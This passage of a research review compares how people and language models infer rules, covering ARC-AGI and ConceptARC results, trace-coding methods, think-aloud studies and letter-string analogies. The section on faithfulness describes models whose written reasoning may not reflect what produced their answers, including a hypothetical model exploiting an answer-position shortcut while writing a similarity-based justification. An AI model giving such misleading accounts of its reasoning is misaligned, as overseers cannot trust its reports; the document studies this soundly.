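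Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend more on the setup. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The scores in the table seem to come from the second setup, in which Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading system had scored below 1 percent six months earlier.

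Much smaller systems also do well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, up from 24.03 percent the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard using a compressed open model and four graphics cards. That entry's agents write programs that transform the grids, test the programs and revise the results. People don't solve the puzzles that way, so a high score supports the success claim but provides little evidence about the process.

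### The ConceptARC study

Beger and colleagues used the simpler ConceptARC set. Each of its 480 puzzles is about one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning models from 2025. The models received each grid either as a colored image or as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color. In some runs, they could also write and run Python code. Every answer had to include the finished grid and a rule in words.

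The human answers came from an earlier online experiment in which people saw images and drew their solutions. The researchers sorted the rules that people and models gave into three classes:

- **Correct-intended:** The rule fits the examples and uses the concept the designers had in mind.
- **Correct-unintended:** The rule fits the examples but uses some other pattern.
- **Incorrect:** The rule does not fit the examples.

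In one puzzle, each grid is a single row of cells, and the answer is the color in the middle. One person's rule began, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude's rule was to find the colors that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest digit, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test row. Three made-up rows show how it can agree with the human rule on some inputs and fail on others.

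| Row | Human rule | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| red, gray, orange (2, 5, 7) | gray | gray |
| yellow, yellow, blue, yellow, yellow (4, 4, 1, 4, 4) | blue | blue |
| orange, red, gray (7, 2, 5) | red | gray |

In the first row, each color appears once, so Claude's rule returns the second smallest digit, 5 (gray), which is also in the middle. In the second row, only blue appears once. The third row has the same colors as the first in a different order, so Claude's rule still returns gray, even though the middle cell is now red. The digits were meant to be arbitrary labels, and someone looking at the colored row would not see them.

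### Right answers from unintended rules

When given the puzzles as text, o3 solved 77.1 percent of them at its medium reasoning setting, compared with 73 percent for people. Access to Python made little difference. The table covers the medium setting with Python, for which the researchers classified the rules stated by all three models. The last four columns break down each solver's correct answers.

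| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 (text) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (text) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

About 27 percent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. Claude solved fewer puzzles than o3 but was more like people, because it stated the intended rule more often when it succeeded.

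The unintended rules also worked less well on the test grids. If we combine the figures for o3's right and wrong answers, its intended rules led to the right grid about 96 percent of the time and its unintended rules about 55 percent, although both kinds fitted all the examples. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes and break ties by the digit for their color. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

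The models also had difficulty with different concepts than people did. o3 solved 80 percent of the puzzles about counting, while people solved 61 percent. On puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, o3 solved 47 percent and people solved 89 percent. Across all 16 concepts, Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and the models'. This is weak evidence against the pattern claim because 16 concepts is a small sample. The cleaning puzzles also require the solver to reproduce most of a large grid, which may be hard for models even when they have the right rule.

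### Right rules with wrong answers

The image version produced the opposite mismatch: models with Python stated the intended rule more often than they solved the puzzle. o3 solved 29.2 percent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 percent. Gemini solved 5.8 percent and stated the rule for 23.5 percent, and Claude solved 6.9 percent and stated it for 14.4 percent. Without Python, no model solved more than 7 percent.

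The models often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused two colors. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49 percent of o3's answers and 77 percent of Gemini's. A researcher who looked only at the grids would conclude that Gemini hardly grasped the concepts, even though much of its trouble was in seeing the puzzle. In Firestone's terms, the models' performance underestimated their competence with images and overestimated it with text.

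### How much the comparison can show

Classifying rules takes judgment, so one team member classified each rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed disagreements. Four coders also independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of coders agreed on 85 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.70, which is decent agreement. Random disagreement between coders would usually make a difference between people and models look smaller, so it is unlikely to have created this one.

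A bias that all the coders share would be more serious, because kappa can't detect it. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase magenta cells that touch a black area reaching the grid's edge. The coders called this rule unintended, but it is close to how a programmer would define "outside", and it would fail mainly on thick shapes, whose inner cells touch no black. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore come from how they express a concept. Counting words in the rules has the same problem. People wrote more about objects and shapes, and models more about cells, rows and values, but a model might describe an object by its cells and still treat it as an object.

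The human data are also incomplete. The coders could not classify 19 percent of the rules that came with people's right answers. Excluding these raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7 to 9 percent. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the size of the difference between people and o3 is still uncertain. The earlier experiment also collected no rules for wrong answers, so we don't know how often people find the right rule and then make a mistake in drawing the answer, as the models did with images.

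People saw only images, while the models in the main comparison read digits. A person given rows of digits might also notice which digits are larger. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the common assumption that a high score on the digit version shows human-like abstraction. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the different rules come from the solver or the format. The image results help only a little. With images, 30 percent of o3's right answers also came with unintended or incorrect rules, but o3 often used Python to analyze the image, so it may have been working with numbers again.

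It is also uncertain whether the stated rules produced the answers. The models' rules matched their grids in 92 to 98 percent of text answers, so the two are unlikely to be unrelated. But the required format put the rule first, so a model may have fitted the grid to the rule it had just written, as GPT-4 may have done on the wudsy task. People apparently stated their rules after solving the puzzle, when they could tidy up their account.

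A single rule is not good evidence of how a model usually solves a puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall percentages stayed about the same, but a model's rule fell in the same class all three times on only 54 to 56 percent of the puzzles. On another run, Claude might well have produced the rule "the middle color".

In a smaller test with a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". Over two runs, its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77 and 81 percent to 63 and 67 percent. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23 percent to 17 and 13 percent. The scores therefore depended on the choice of characters, which has nothing to do with the rules. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the digits, but the symbols may also be harder for a model to read as a grid.

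GPT-5.2 is also out of date. It solved less than a quarter of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-6.2 solves nearly all of them. The 27 percent figure for unintended rules describes o3, and newer models may rely on such rules more or less often.

### How people arrive at their rules

People seem able to find the intended rules for ConceptARC. At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles. On the original ARC puzzles, people's rules differ from the designer's more often, and their mistakes show what they tend to assume.

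In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 ARC puzzles each and recorded every change they made to the grids. In the larger of two experiments, 220 online participants solved 80 percent of their puzzles within three attempts. Puzzles with more complex rules were harder, and people studied them longer before they began to draw. Grid size, the number of colors and the number of cells to change made no reliable difference, so the main difficulty was finding the rule. People started drawing sooner as the session went on, but their accuracy fell slightly, so practice didn't help them find the rule.

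Many people made the same mistakes. In one puzzle, they had to complete a rotating pattern. Fifty-four people got it right on their first attempt, but three wrong answers combined were more common. People who independently draw the same wrong grid have probably inferred the same wrong rule. Researchers can therefore learn about human induction from wrong answers, even without asking people to state the rule.

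*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses this idea on a much larger scale. It draws on *H-ARC* (2024), which collected answers to 800 ARC puzzles from more than 1,700 people. The researchers kept 6,261 different wrong grids that seemed to come from a mistaken rule and looked for programs that would explain them. They also collected reasoning models' errors on 400 of the puzzles. Many of the unintended rules in the ConceptARC study were more complicated than the intended ones, like Claude's rule for the middle color. If people's mistaken rules turn out to be simpler than models' on the same puzzles, the difference would be a useful behavioral signature, because it would reflect the kind of rule a solver falls back on, not just how often it fails.

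Records of people's moves are harder to interpret because the software determines which actions it can record. *ARCTraj* (2025) records actions on whole objects, while H-ARC mainly records changes to individual cells, so the shorter and more abstract records in ARCTraj don't by themselves show that people think in objects. People's own descriptions are better evidence. Beger and colleagues cite an analysis of the H-ARC descriptions which found that people used the concepts Chollet intended, such as objects, number and basic geometry.

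### Repeating the test on a newer model

The ConceptARC puzzles and the classified rules are public, so a researcher can repeat the study without starting from nothing.

1. **Prepare the puzzles.** Leave out the fifth task in the "Order" group, which has a misplaced cell in one example. The set has been public since 2023, so add new puzzles of similar difficulty. Run each puzzle again with the digits reassigned to different colors, which should not affect a solver who uses the intended rule.
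2. **Collect the model's answers.** Ask for the rule and the grid together, in text and in images, and run each puzzle at least three times. Report whether the model could use code. Score harmless formatting differences separately: Claude's accuracy without Python rose from 60.2 to 72.5 percent when the researchers accepted grids with extra brackets or commas.
3. **Collect new human answers.** Ask people for their rule after every attempt, right or wrong, and give some of them digits instead of colors.
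4. **Classify the rules.** Mix human and model rules together, hide who wrote them, and have at least two people code them independently. The wording may still give a model away, so it helps to train the coders on the published classifications first. One hundred right answers are enough to tell a rate of 27 percent from one of 9 percent, because the margin of error is about 9 points. They are too few to tell 27 percent from 20.
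5. **Test the rules on new grids.** For each unintended rule, make a test grid on which it and the intended rule give different answers, like the third row in the example above. Then give the model the original examples with this new grid. *PotARCin* (2026) takes a related approach to ARC-AGI-1, testing whether a model can reuse the rule it has inferred on closely related problems. If the model gives the answer that the intended rule predicts, its stated rule was probably a poor description of what it had learned. If it gives the other answer, the unintended rule was more than an odd choice of words.

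## Coding reasoning traces

A solver's final rule doesn't show how the solver found it. A person who answers "powers of two" may have considered only that rule, or may have considered "even numbers" first and dropped it. Researchers can learn more by asking people to think aloud and comparing the transcripts with reasoning models' traces. To make the two comparable, they use trace coding, which means following written instructions to assign parts of each record to categories, such as "proposes a rule" or "checks a rule against an example".

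1. **Collect the records.** Have people think aloud and models write traces on the same problems.
2. **Write a codebook.** Define each category and give examples of what counts and what doesn't.
3. **Hide the source.** Remove obvious signs of who produced each record, and don't tell the coders.
4. **Check agreement.** Have at least two coders label the same sample independently.
5. **Correct for length.** A longer record will contain more of nearly everything.
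6. **Compare.** Look at right and wrong answers separately as well as together.

Two recent studies carried out parts of this procedure on an unusually large scale, although neither used a classic induction task.

### What people say when they think aloud

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made the standard case for think-aloud protocols in 1980. People working on a problem hold some information in mind, and saying it aloud only requires putting it into words. Experimenters should therefore ask people to say whatever comes to mind, not to explain it. Explaining a step may require people to come up with reasons they would not otherwise have considered, which could change how they solve the problem.

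A think-aloud protocol is incomplete because people don't mention steps so familiar that they no longer notice them. Someone who sees 16, 8, 2 and 64 may say "powers of two" at once, and the transcript won't show where the idea came from. This is a serious gap for research on induction, since a large part of what we want to know is where hypotheses come from.

Another objection is that thinking aloud may change how people think. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, report that Russo and colleagues found some support for this in 1989, while Fox and colleagues found no such effect in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies. Coding also takes so long that the classic studies had only one or a few participants, too few to compare people who thought aloud with people who worked in silence.

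Wurgaft and colleagues had people play the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. They assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to play without that instruction, so they could compare the two groups. Everyone had up to three minutes for each of ten problems, and software reminded people in the think-aloud group to talk when they went quiet.

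On the same problems, the control group solved 53 percent and the speakers 49 percent, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.067). The speakers were reliably slower, at 125 seconds per problem compared with 118. People who spoke found much the same problems hard as people who didn't. The success rates on each problem correlated at 0.79 between speakers and controls, which is not significantly lower than the 0.83 between two random groups of speakers.

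This is reassuring for arithmetic, but the same problems can be hard for people using different methods, and the control group covered only 30 of the 200 problems. Talking may also affect induction more, since burdening people's memory changed their conclusions in the number game, and talking might be a similar burden. A think-aloud study of induction therefore needs its own silent control group, and should compare the rules people settle on as well as how often they succeed.

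Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of the 6,400 trials because the person had said nothing relevant to the task. If people tend to go quiet when they are stuck, the remaining transcripts underrepresent the moments when they were looking for a new idea.

### Concrete and general codes

Wurgaft and colleagues turned each transcript into a graph. Each point is a set of numbers the player still has, and each arrow is an operation that leads from one set to another. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 12, and someone says, "Twelve times two is 24, and four minus three is one, so 24 times one." The coder draws an arrow from {2, 3, 4, 12} to {3, 4, 24}, then one to {1, 24}, then one to {24}. A program can check the arithmetic, and two coders who hear "twelve times two" will usually draw the same arrow.

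A graph of this kind suits only one game. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, revised in 2026, wanted a codebook that would fit any problem. From earlier theories in cognitive science they assembled 28 elements in four groups:

- **Properties of valid reasoning**, such as logical coherence.
- **Controls**, which select and monitor the reasoning. Self-awareness, for example, means assessing one's own knowledge and abilities.
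- **Representations**, or ways of organizing information, such as by cause and effect or by order in time.
- **Operations**, such as checking a step, going back to an earlier one, or reasoning forward from known facts.

For each element, the coder marks the passages that show it and gives the whole trace a score of 0 (absent), 1 (partially present) or 2 (present). The codebook provides a definition, signs to look for and scored examples. For abstraction, a trace gets a 1 if the solver occasionally generalizes from examples and a 2 if the solver does so consistently. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a solver generalizes occasionally or consistently.

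The coder also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) reports the share of a model's steps that fall into each of six categories teachers know from lesson planning: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. In one example, a model works out a mechanic's revenue and then rechecks every sum. Evaluation makes up a much larger share of that trace if the coder counts each rechecked sum as a step than if the coder counts all the rechecking as one step.

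### Agreement between coders

Most of this research uses a language model to code the traces because coding by hand takes so long. In Wurgaft and colleagues' study, two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, which took each of them more than eight hours on average. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74.

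The automated coding was less reliable. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much one coder's graph would have to change to match another's. All seven language models they tried differed from the two human coders significantly more than the human coders differed from each other. The best models' graphs usually looked sensible and contained the path to the answer, so they are good enough for estimating, say, how often people multiply, but riskier for studying one person's search in detail.

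Other codebooks have given very different results. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) sorts passages from models' traces into eight operations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) codes the actions of AI agents, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) codes the traces of AI systems that do research. Except in the last row, the table gives kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

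| Source | Model used as coder | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* | GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | gpt-oss-120B | one person only | 0.11 to 0.43 in four categories |
| *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* | a language model | 92.6% raw agreement | 95.7% raw agreement |

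The two highest results need qualification. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues compared only the labels, after the model had already divided the traces into steps, and one of the researchers separately checked the divisions in 50 samples. The raw percentages in the last row are not corrected for chance, so they could overstate agreement between coders if most categories are rare.

The lowest agreement figures come from 56 steps of agents' work. The human coded reasoning in 8 of them and the model coded it in 18, so any conclusion about how much these agents reason would depend heavily on whether the human or the model did the coding. Since agreement varies this much, evidence that a model can apply one codebook doesn't show that it can apply another.

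Li and colleagues report no agreement coefficient for their trace coding. GPT-4.1 applied the 28 definitions, which the team had refined using two people's scores for a pilot set of human transcripts. The same two people reviewed GPT-4.1's labels in each round of refinement, so the pilot set isn't an independent test. The paper's only agreement coefficient, 0.593, is for a separate coding of research articles. We therefore don't know how often a careful human reader would have given the same scores as GPT-4.1, or whether GPT-4.1 was equally accurate for people and models.

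Li and colleagues also don't describe hiding the source of each trace from the coder. Hiding it is difficult because the wording can reveal the source. In their example about a friend who is slow to answer texts, the person says "my friend" and the model refers to "the situation the user described." Rewriting all the traces in the same style could help, but it might remove hesitations that matter. A simpler check is to have the coders guess the source of each trace, and to report how often they are right.

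### Human and model traces on 30 shared problems

Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems that require no expertise. Ten were story problems, in which the solver extracts quantities from a story and calculates an answer. Ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were case analyses, which have several defensible answers. The researchers compared 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from 236 people with 450 traces from 15 open reasoning models, which had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and each wrote one trace per problem.

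The median model trace had 475 words and the median human transcript 326. Li and colleagues corrected for this with the formula

corrected score = score × log(368) / log(words in the trace)

where 368 is the median length of all the traces. Under this correction, 10 elements in a transcript of 100 words count for as much as 15 elements in a trace of 1,000 words. Dividing by the logarithm is better than dividing by the length itself, because the scores rise quickly in short traces and slowly in long ones.

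The correction may still be too weak. It fully removes the effect of length only if the number of elements is proportional to the logarithm of length. Suppose humans and models alike show 5 elements in 100 words and 15 in 1,000. The corrected figures would be 6.4 and 12.8, so the longer trace would still seem to show richer reasoning. Comparing human and model traces of equal length would avoid this problem.

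After the correction, 25 of the 28 elements were more frequent in the model traces, and every element that people used also appeared in the models. Context awareness, which means taking account of one's circumstances and of other people, scored 22 percent higher in people, and self-awareness scored 7.5 percent higher. The remaining element, spatial organization, was nearly absent from both. Li and colleagues conclude that models have nearly all the elements of human reasoning but differ from people in how they monitor and control it.

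The comparison of right and wrong answers complicates this conclusion. The table gives average corrected scores for six of the elements.

| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Sequential organization | 1.50 | 0.84 | 1.89 | 1.56 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Context awareness | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
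| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Abstraction | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

When both were right, models scored slightly higher than people on self-awareness. People scored higher overall because they expressed more of it when they were wrong, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems", and because they were wrong much more often. Only 38 percent of the human answers counted as right, while the averages imply about 80 percent for the models. The difference in self-awareness is therefore partly due to how often each group was right.

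The wording of the problems may also explain some of the difference. The problem about the friend begins, "You feel disconnected from a close friend," so a person can easily answer as if this had happened to them. In the paper's human example, the speaker says that timely texting matters to them, and this passage is labeled self-awareness. The remark is about feelings, whereas the codebook defines self-awareness as assessing one's knowledge, one's abilities and whether one can solve the task.

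People's logical coherence fell sharply when their answers were wrong, but the models' hardly fell. Li and colleagues suggest that language models produce consistent text by default, so a trace can read well even when the reasoning behind it has failed. If so, models differ from people in this respect, and how sensible a trace sounds may be a poor guide to whether the model's answer is right.

But the human transcripts were automatic transcriptions of speech, and a speaker who is lost may start sentences without finishing them. In writing, the same person might delete the false starts. GPT-4.1 both scored coherence and judged the answers, comparing each answer with a reference. For problems without a checkable answer, the reference came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rambling transcript could therefore lose points for coherence and also count as wrong, even if the person's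 advice was good. Asking some participants to write out their thoughts, and having people judge the answers, would show how much of the gap is due to these choices.

People and models also reacted differently to less structured problems. From story problems to case analyses, the models' verification score fell by 0.76 and people's by 0.16. Self-awareness fell by 0.16 in models and rose by 0.12 in people. Li and colleagues think that training on answers a program can verify taught the models to check their work, and that they therefore check less when there is nothing to recalculate. This explanation is plausible and more specific than most in this literature. It predicts that a model trained without checkable answers would show a smaller drop. However, people's verification score had less room to fall, because they verified less than the models overall.

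### From shared categories to a shared process

Finding the same categories in people and models is weak evidence that they reason by the same process, because the categories are broad. Anyone who solves a story problem in words will put steps in order and reason forward from the given facts. Li and colleagues found that largely the same elements predicted success in both groups, but they acknowledge that this could reflect what any reasoner must do to solve the problems. Marr's two cash registers would both be coded as "adds the prices", although they add in different ways.

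Training is another possible explanation, because the text that models learn from includes worked solutions, corrections and remarks such as "let me check that." A model would reproduce these forms even if they played no part in finding the answer. A program could print "Let me double-check" after every result without checking anything, and a coder who went by the words would mark it as verification. The fifteen models in the comparison are also not independent, because six of them learned from the outputs of the same model, DeepSeek-R1.

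Using a model as the coder may make people and models look more different than they are. GPT-4.1 may detect a step more readily in tidy prose than in a spoken fragment, which would raise the models' scores on most elements. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their coders only on human transcripts, so their results don't show how large this bias might be. To measure it, human coders could code a sample of both human and model traces, and their codes could be compared with GPT-4.1's to see whether the two differ in the same way for each.

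The choice of tasks limits what either study can show about induction. In the Game of 24, the player knows all the rules from the start and searches for a sequence of operations. The 30 shared problems mostly involve calculation, advice or judgment. The element closest to induction is abstraction, defined as generalizing from specific cases. For both people and models, it was about as frequent in wrong answers as in right ones, as one would expect if success on these problems didn't depend on it. In a rule-learning task, abstraction might distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and people and models might differ on it much more or much less.

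### Whether a trace reflects what produced the answer

The comparison so far has assumed that traces are faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose the right option in a set of property-induction questions is always the first one. A model might pick up on this and choose the first option while writing a trace about how closely robins resemble sparrows. A coder would mark the trace as comparing similarities, although similarity played no part in the answer, and even perfect agreement between coders would not reveal the mistake.

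Ericsson and Simon's argument doesn't carry over to models because it relies on a theory of human memory in which speech only puts into words what a person already has in mind. A model's trace is part of the input for whatever the model writes next, so it can help cause an answer without accurately describing how the model computed it. The trace can also be largely unnecessary, as Vankov and colleagues found on most of their tasks.

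Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace influence later ones. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence, left the others in place, and had the model regenerate a later sentence at temperature 0. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one.

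Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions based on these results. Each question marked one sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it. It also showed what the model had written after the deletion. The participants chose the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40 percent of the time.

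One of the questions shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead began to say what it should find first. Another earlier sentence looks like the more obvious source because it restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 meters.

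Levy and colleagues conclude that readers should treat a trace as something to investigate, not as an explanation. The experiment supports this, but it measures a particular kind of dependence. Deleting "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but the figure of 60 meters still came from the problem itself. Readers may have been looking for the source of the information, while the test measured what prompted the next sentence. Deletion can also miss the model's use of information that appears twice. If the problem and an earlier sentence both give the length of a sprint, removing the sentence may change nothing even if the model had been using it.

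A coder can't infer causes from the text of a trace alone, which matters for studies that code the order of steps. Li and colleagues summarize traces as chains in which one element follows another. They find that models usually start building a solution at once, while successful traces begin by picking out the relevant features of the problem. These chains are based on where each passage appears in the text, so they describe the order in which a model writes. We would need further evidence to say that an earlier step led to a later one.

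In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, GPT-5 labeled passages with one of eight operations. The researchers then tried to tell the operations apart using the internal activity of the model that wrote the passages. They succeeded, most clearly in the middle layers. The labels therefore correspond to something in the model's internal state, and the stronger result in the middle layers suggests that this is more than the identity of single words.

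This modestly supports trace coding. To write a checking sentence, a network has to represent that kind of sentence in some way, whether or not the checking affects the answer. The researchers also kept only traces that led to right answers, so their result doesn't apply to the coherent but failing traces that worried Li and colleagues. To find out whether the network's internal activity affects the answer, one would have to change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

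### Testing coded traces against later choices

Trace coding is more reliable when it compares models with each other, since all their traces are written text. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that remembering made up 28 percent of the steps in Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning traces on mathematics problems, compared with 9 to 14 percent for six other models. Two Qwen3 models spent about a quarter of their steps on evaluation. These shares depend on how the coder divided the traces, but the same coder divided all of them. They are useful descriptions of how models write, and a sudden change between two versions of a model would be worth investigating.

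Researchers can also use codes to find ways to improve a model. Li and colleagues turned the order of steps in successful traces into written guidance and placed it before new problems. The five most accurate models gained 9.7 percentage points on poorly structured problems, but the five least accurate lost an average of 3.6 points across all problem types. The comparison was with no guidance, so another detailed prompt might have helped as much. The result doesn't depend on whether the original traces were faithful, because it measures only how the guidance affected accuracy.

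The most promising way to test claims about process is to check the verbal record against choices. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used data from 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote small programs that might explain each person's choices. In one condition it saw only some of the choices, and in the other it also saw what the person had said. The researchers then tested the programs on ten choices left out of the prompt.

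Programs based on both speech and choices fitted the new choices significantly better on average than programs based on choices alone, and fitted them better for about 60 percent of the people. For 69 percent, the best program was of a different type when speech was included. For some people, for example, it changed from one that compares the options directly to one that first combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. Some of these changes may be chance, because several types of program can often fit the same choices. Rerunning the search without the speech would show how many. The better fit to new choices is stronger evidence that people's words contained information about how they were deciding.

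Xie and colleagues' method would suit the number game, although they did not study induction. People would think aloud and models would write traces as the examples arrived one at a time. Coders would record which rules the solver had mentioned so far and which ones it had rejected, instead of general categories such as abstraction. Someone who has mentioned only "numbers around 30" should then accept 32 and reject 60, and someone who has switched to "multiples of three" should accept 60 and reject 32. For each solver, the researcher would test whether the coded rules predict the next judgments better than the earlier judgments alone, and better than the rules from another solver's record. If they did so for people but not for a model, the model's trace would be a poor guide to its answers, even if it sounded human.

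## Changing the problem or the model's internals to identify the process

Two solvers can give the same answer to every problem in a test and still work in different ways. To tell them apart, a researcher can look for a change that should alter one solver's answers but not the other's. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans by hiding the questioner's face from the horse, which would have made no difference if the horse could do arithmetic. With language models, researchers can change the problem or change the network while it works on the problem.

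### Letter-string analogies

If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced letter-string problems like this one in the 1980s to study how people see analogies. They are also small induction problems, because the solver has to infer a rule from one example.

One solver might answer *i j k m* by working out which letter follows *l* in whatever alphabet the problem uses. Another might give the same answer because it has memorized that *m* follows *l* or recalls similar puzzles from its training data. A researcher can make their answers differ by supplying a new alphabet that begins *x y l k w b f z t n j r q*. The researcher then shows that *x y l k* becomes *x y l w* and asks the solver to change *t n j r* in the same way. A solver that uses the new alphabet answers *t n j q*, while one that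 relies on the ordinary alphabet answers *t n j s*.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls such altered problems counterfactual tasks. One example is arithmetic in base 9, where 15 + 14 is 30 instead of 29. A model with a general procedure should do about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, and one with a procedure tailored to the usual conditions should do worse. The models tested usually did worse, but still better than chance, so their procedures were probably general in part.

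The dispute over letter strings began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which tested GPT-3 and 57 students on problems that used the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. It also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as the students did, with a correlation of 0.7 across 41 kinds. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

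Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, then shuffled the alphabet and changed the size of the steps, so that a rule might replace the last letter with the one two places later. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 percent on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students did about as well as before. GPT-3 still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting letters, which only require deleting or rearranging the given letters, without finding a new one in the alphabet.

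Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually, reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy hardly changed, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less accurate, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75 percent of these problems, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. On the hardest problems, people solved only 26 percent, and changing the alphabet had little effect on the accuracy of people or models.

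The models' errors also differed from people's. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. When people were wrong, they had often found another rule that fitted the example. For instance, when *f g h i* became *f g h j*, some changed *e f g h* to *e f g j*, as if the rule were "replace the last letter with *j*." Such answers made up 39 percent of people's errors, 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's.

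### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered problems require the solver to count places in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are bad at counting. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time. On this view, the shuffled alphabet added counting as an auxiliary task demand, so GPT-4's failures were weak evidence about its grasp of analogies.

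The researchers tested this by using a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up each letter's position. GPT-4 solved 21.7 percent of the problems on its own, while the version with code did about as well as people. When that version was told not to use code, its accuracy fell to 22.5 percent, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped less and left it well below people. With code, 38 percent of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, almost the same share as for people.

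In one group of ten problems reported in a preprint of the reply (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), the added letter was two places further along. GPT-4 got nine wrong, and on those nine it used a step of one without using code to measure the step in the example. On the tenth, it measured the step with code and answered correctly.

This is good evidence that difficulty with counting contributed to the failures, but it can't explain all of them. In Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems the steps were one letter long, so the solver only had to find the next or previous letter. When asked directly, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly in the altered alphabets, and it named the previous one correctly at least 97 percent of the time. Counting therefore explains the failures with two-letter steps better than those with one-letter steps.

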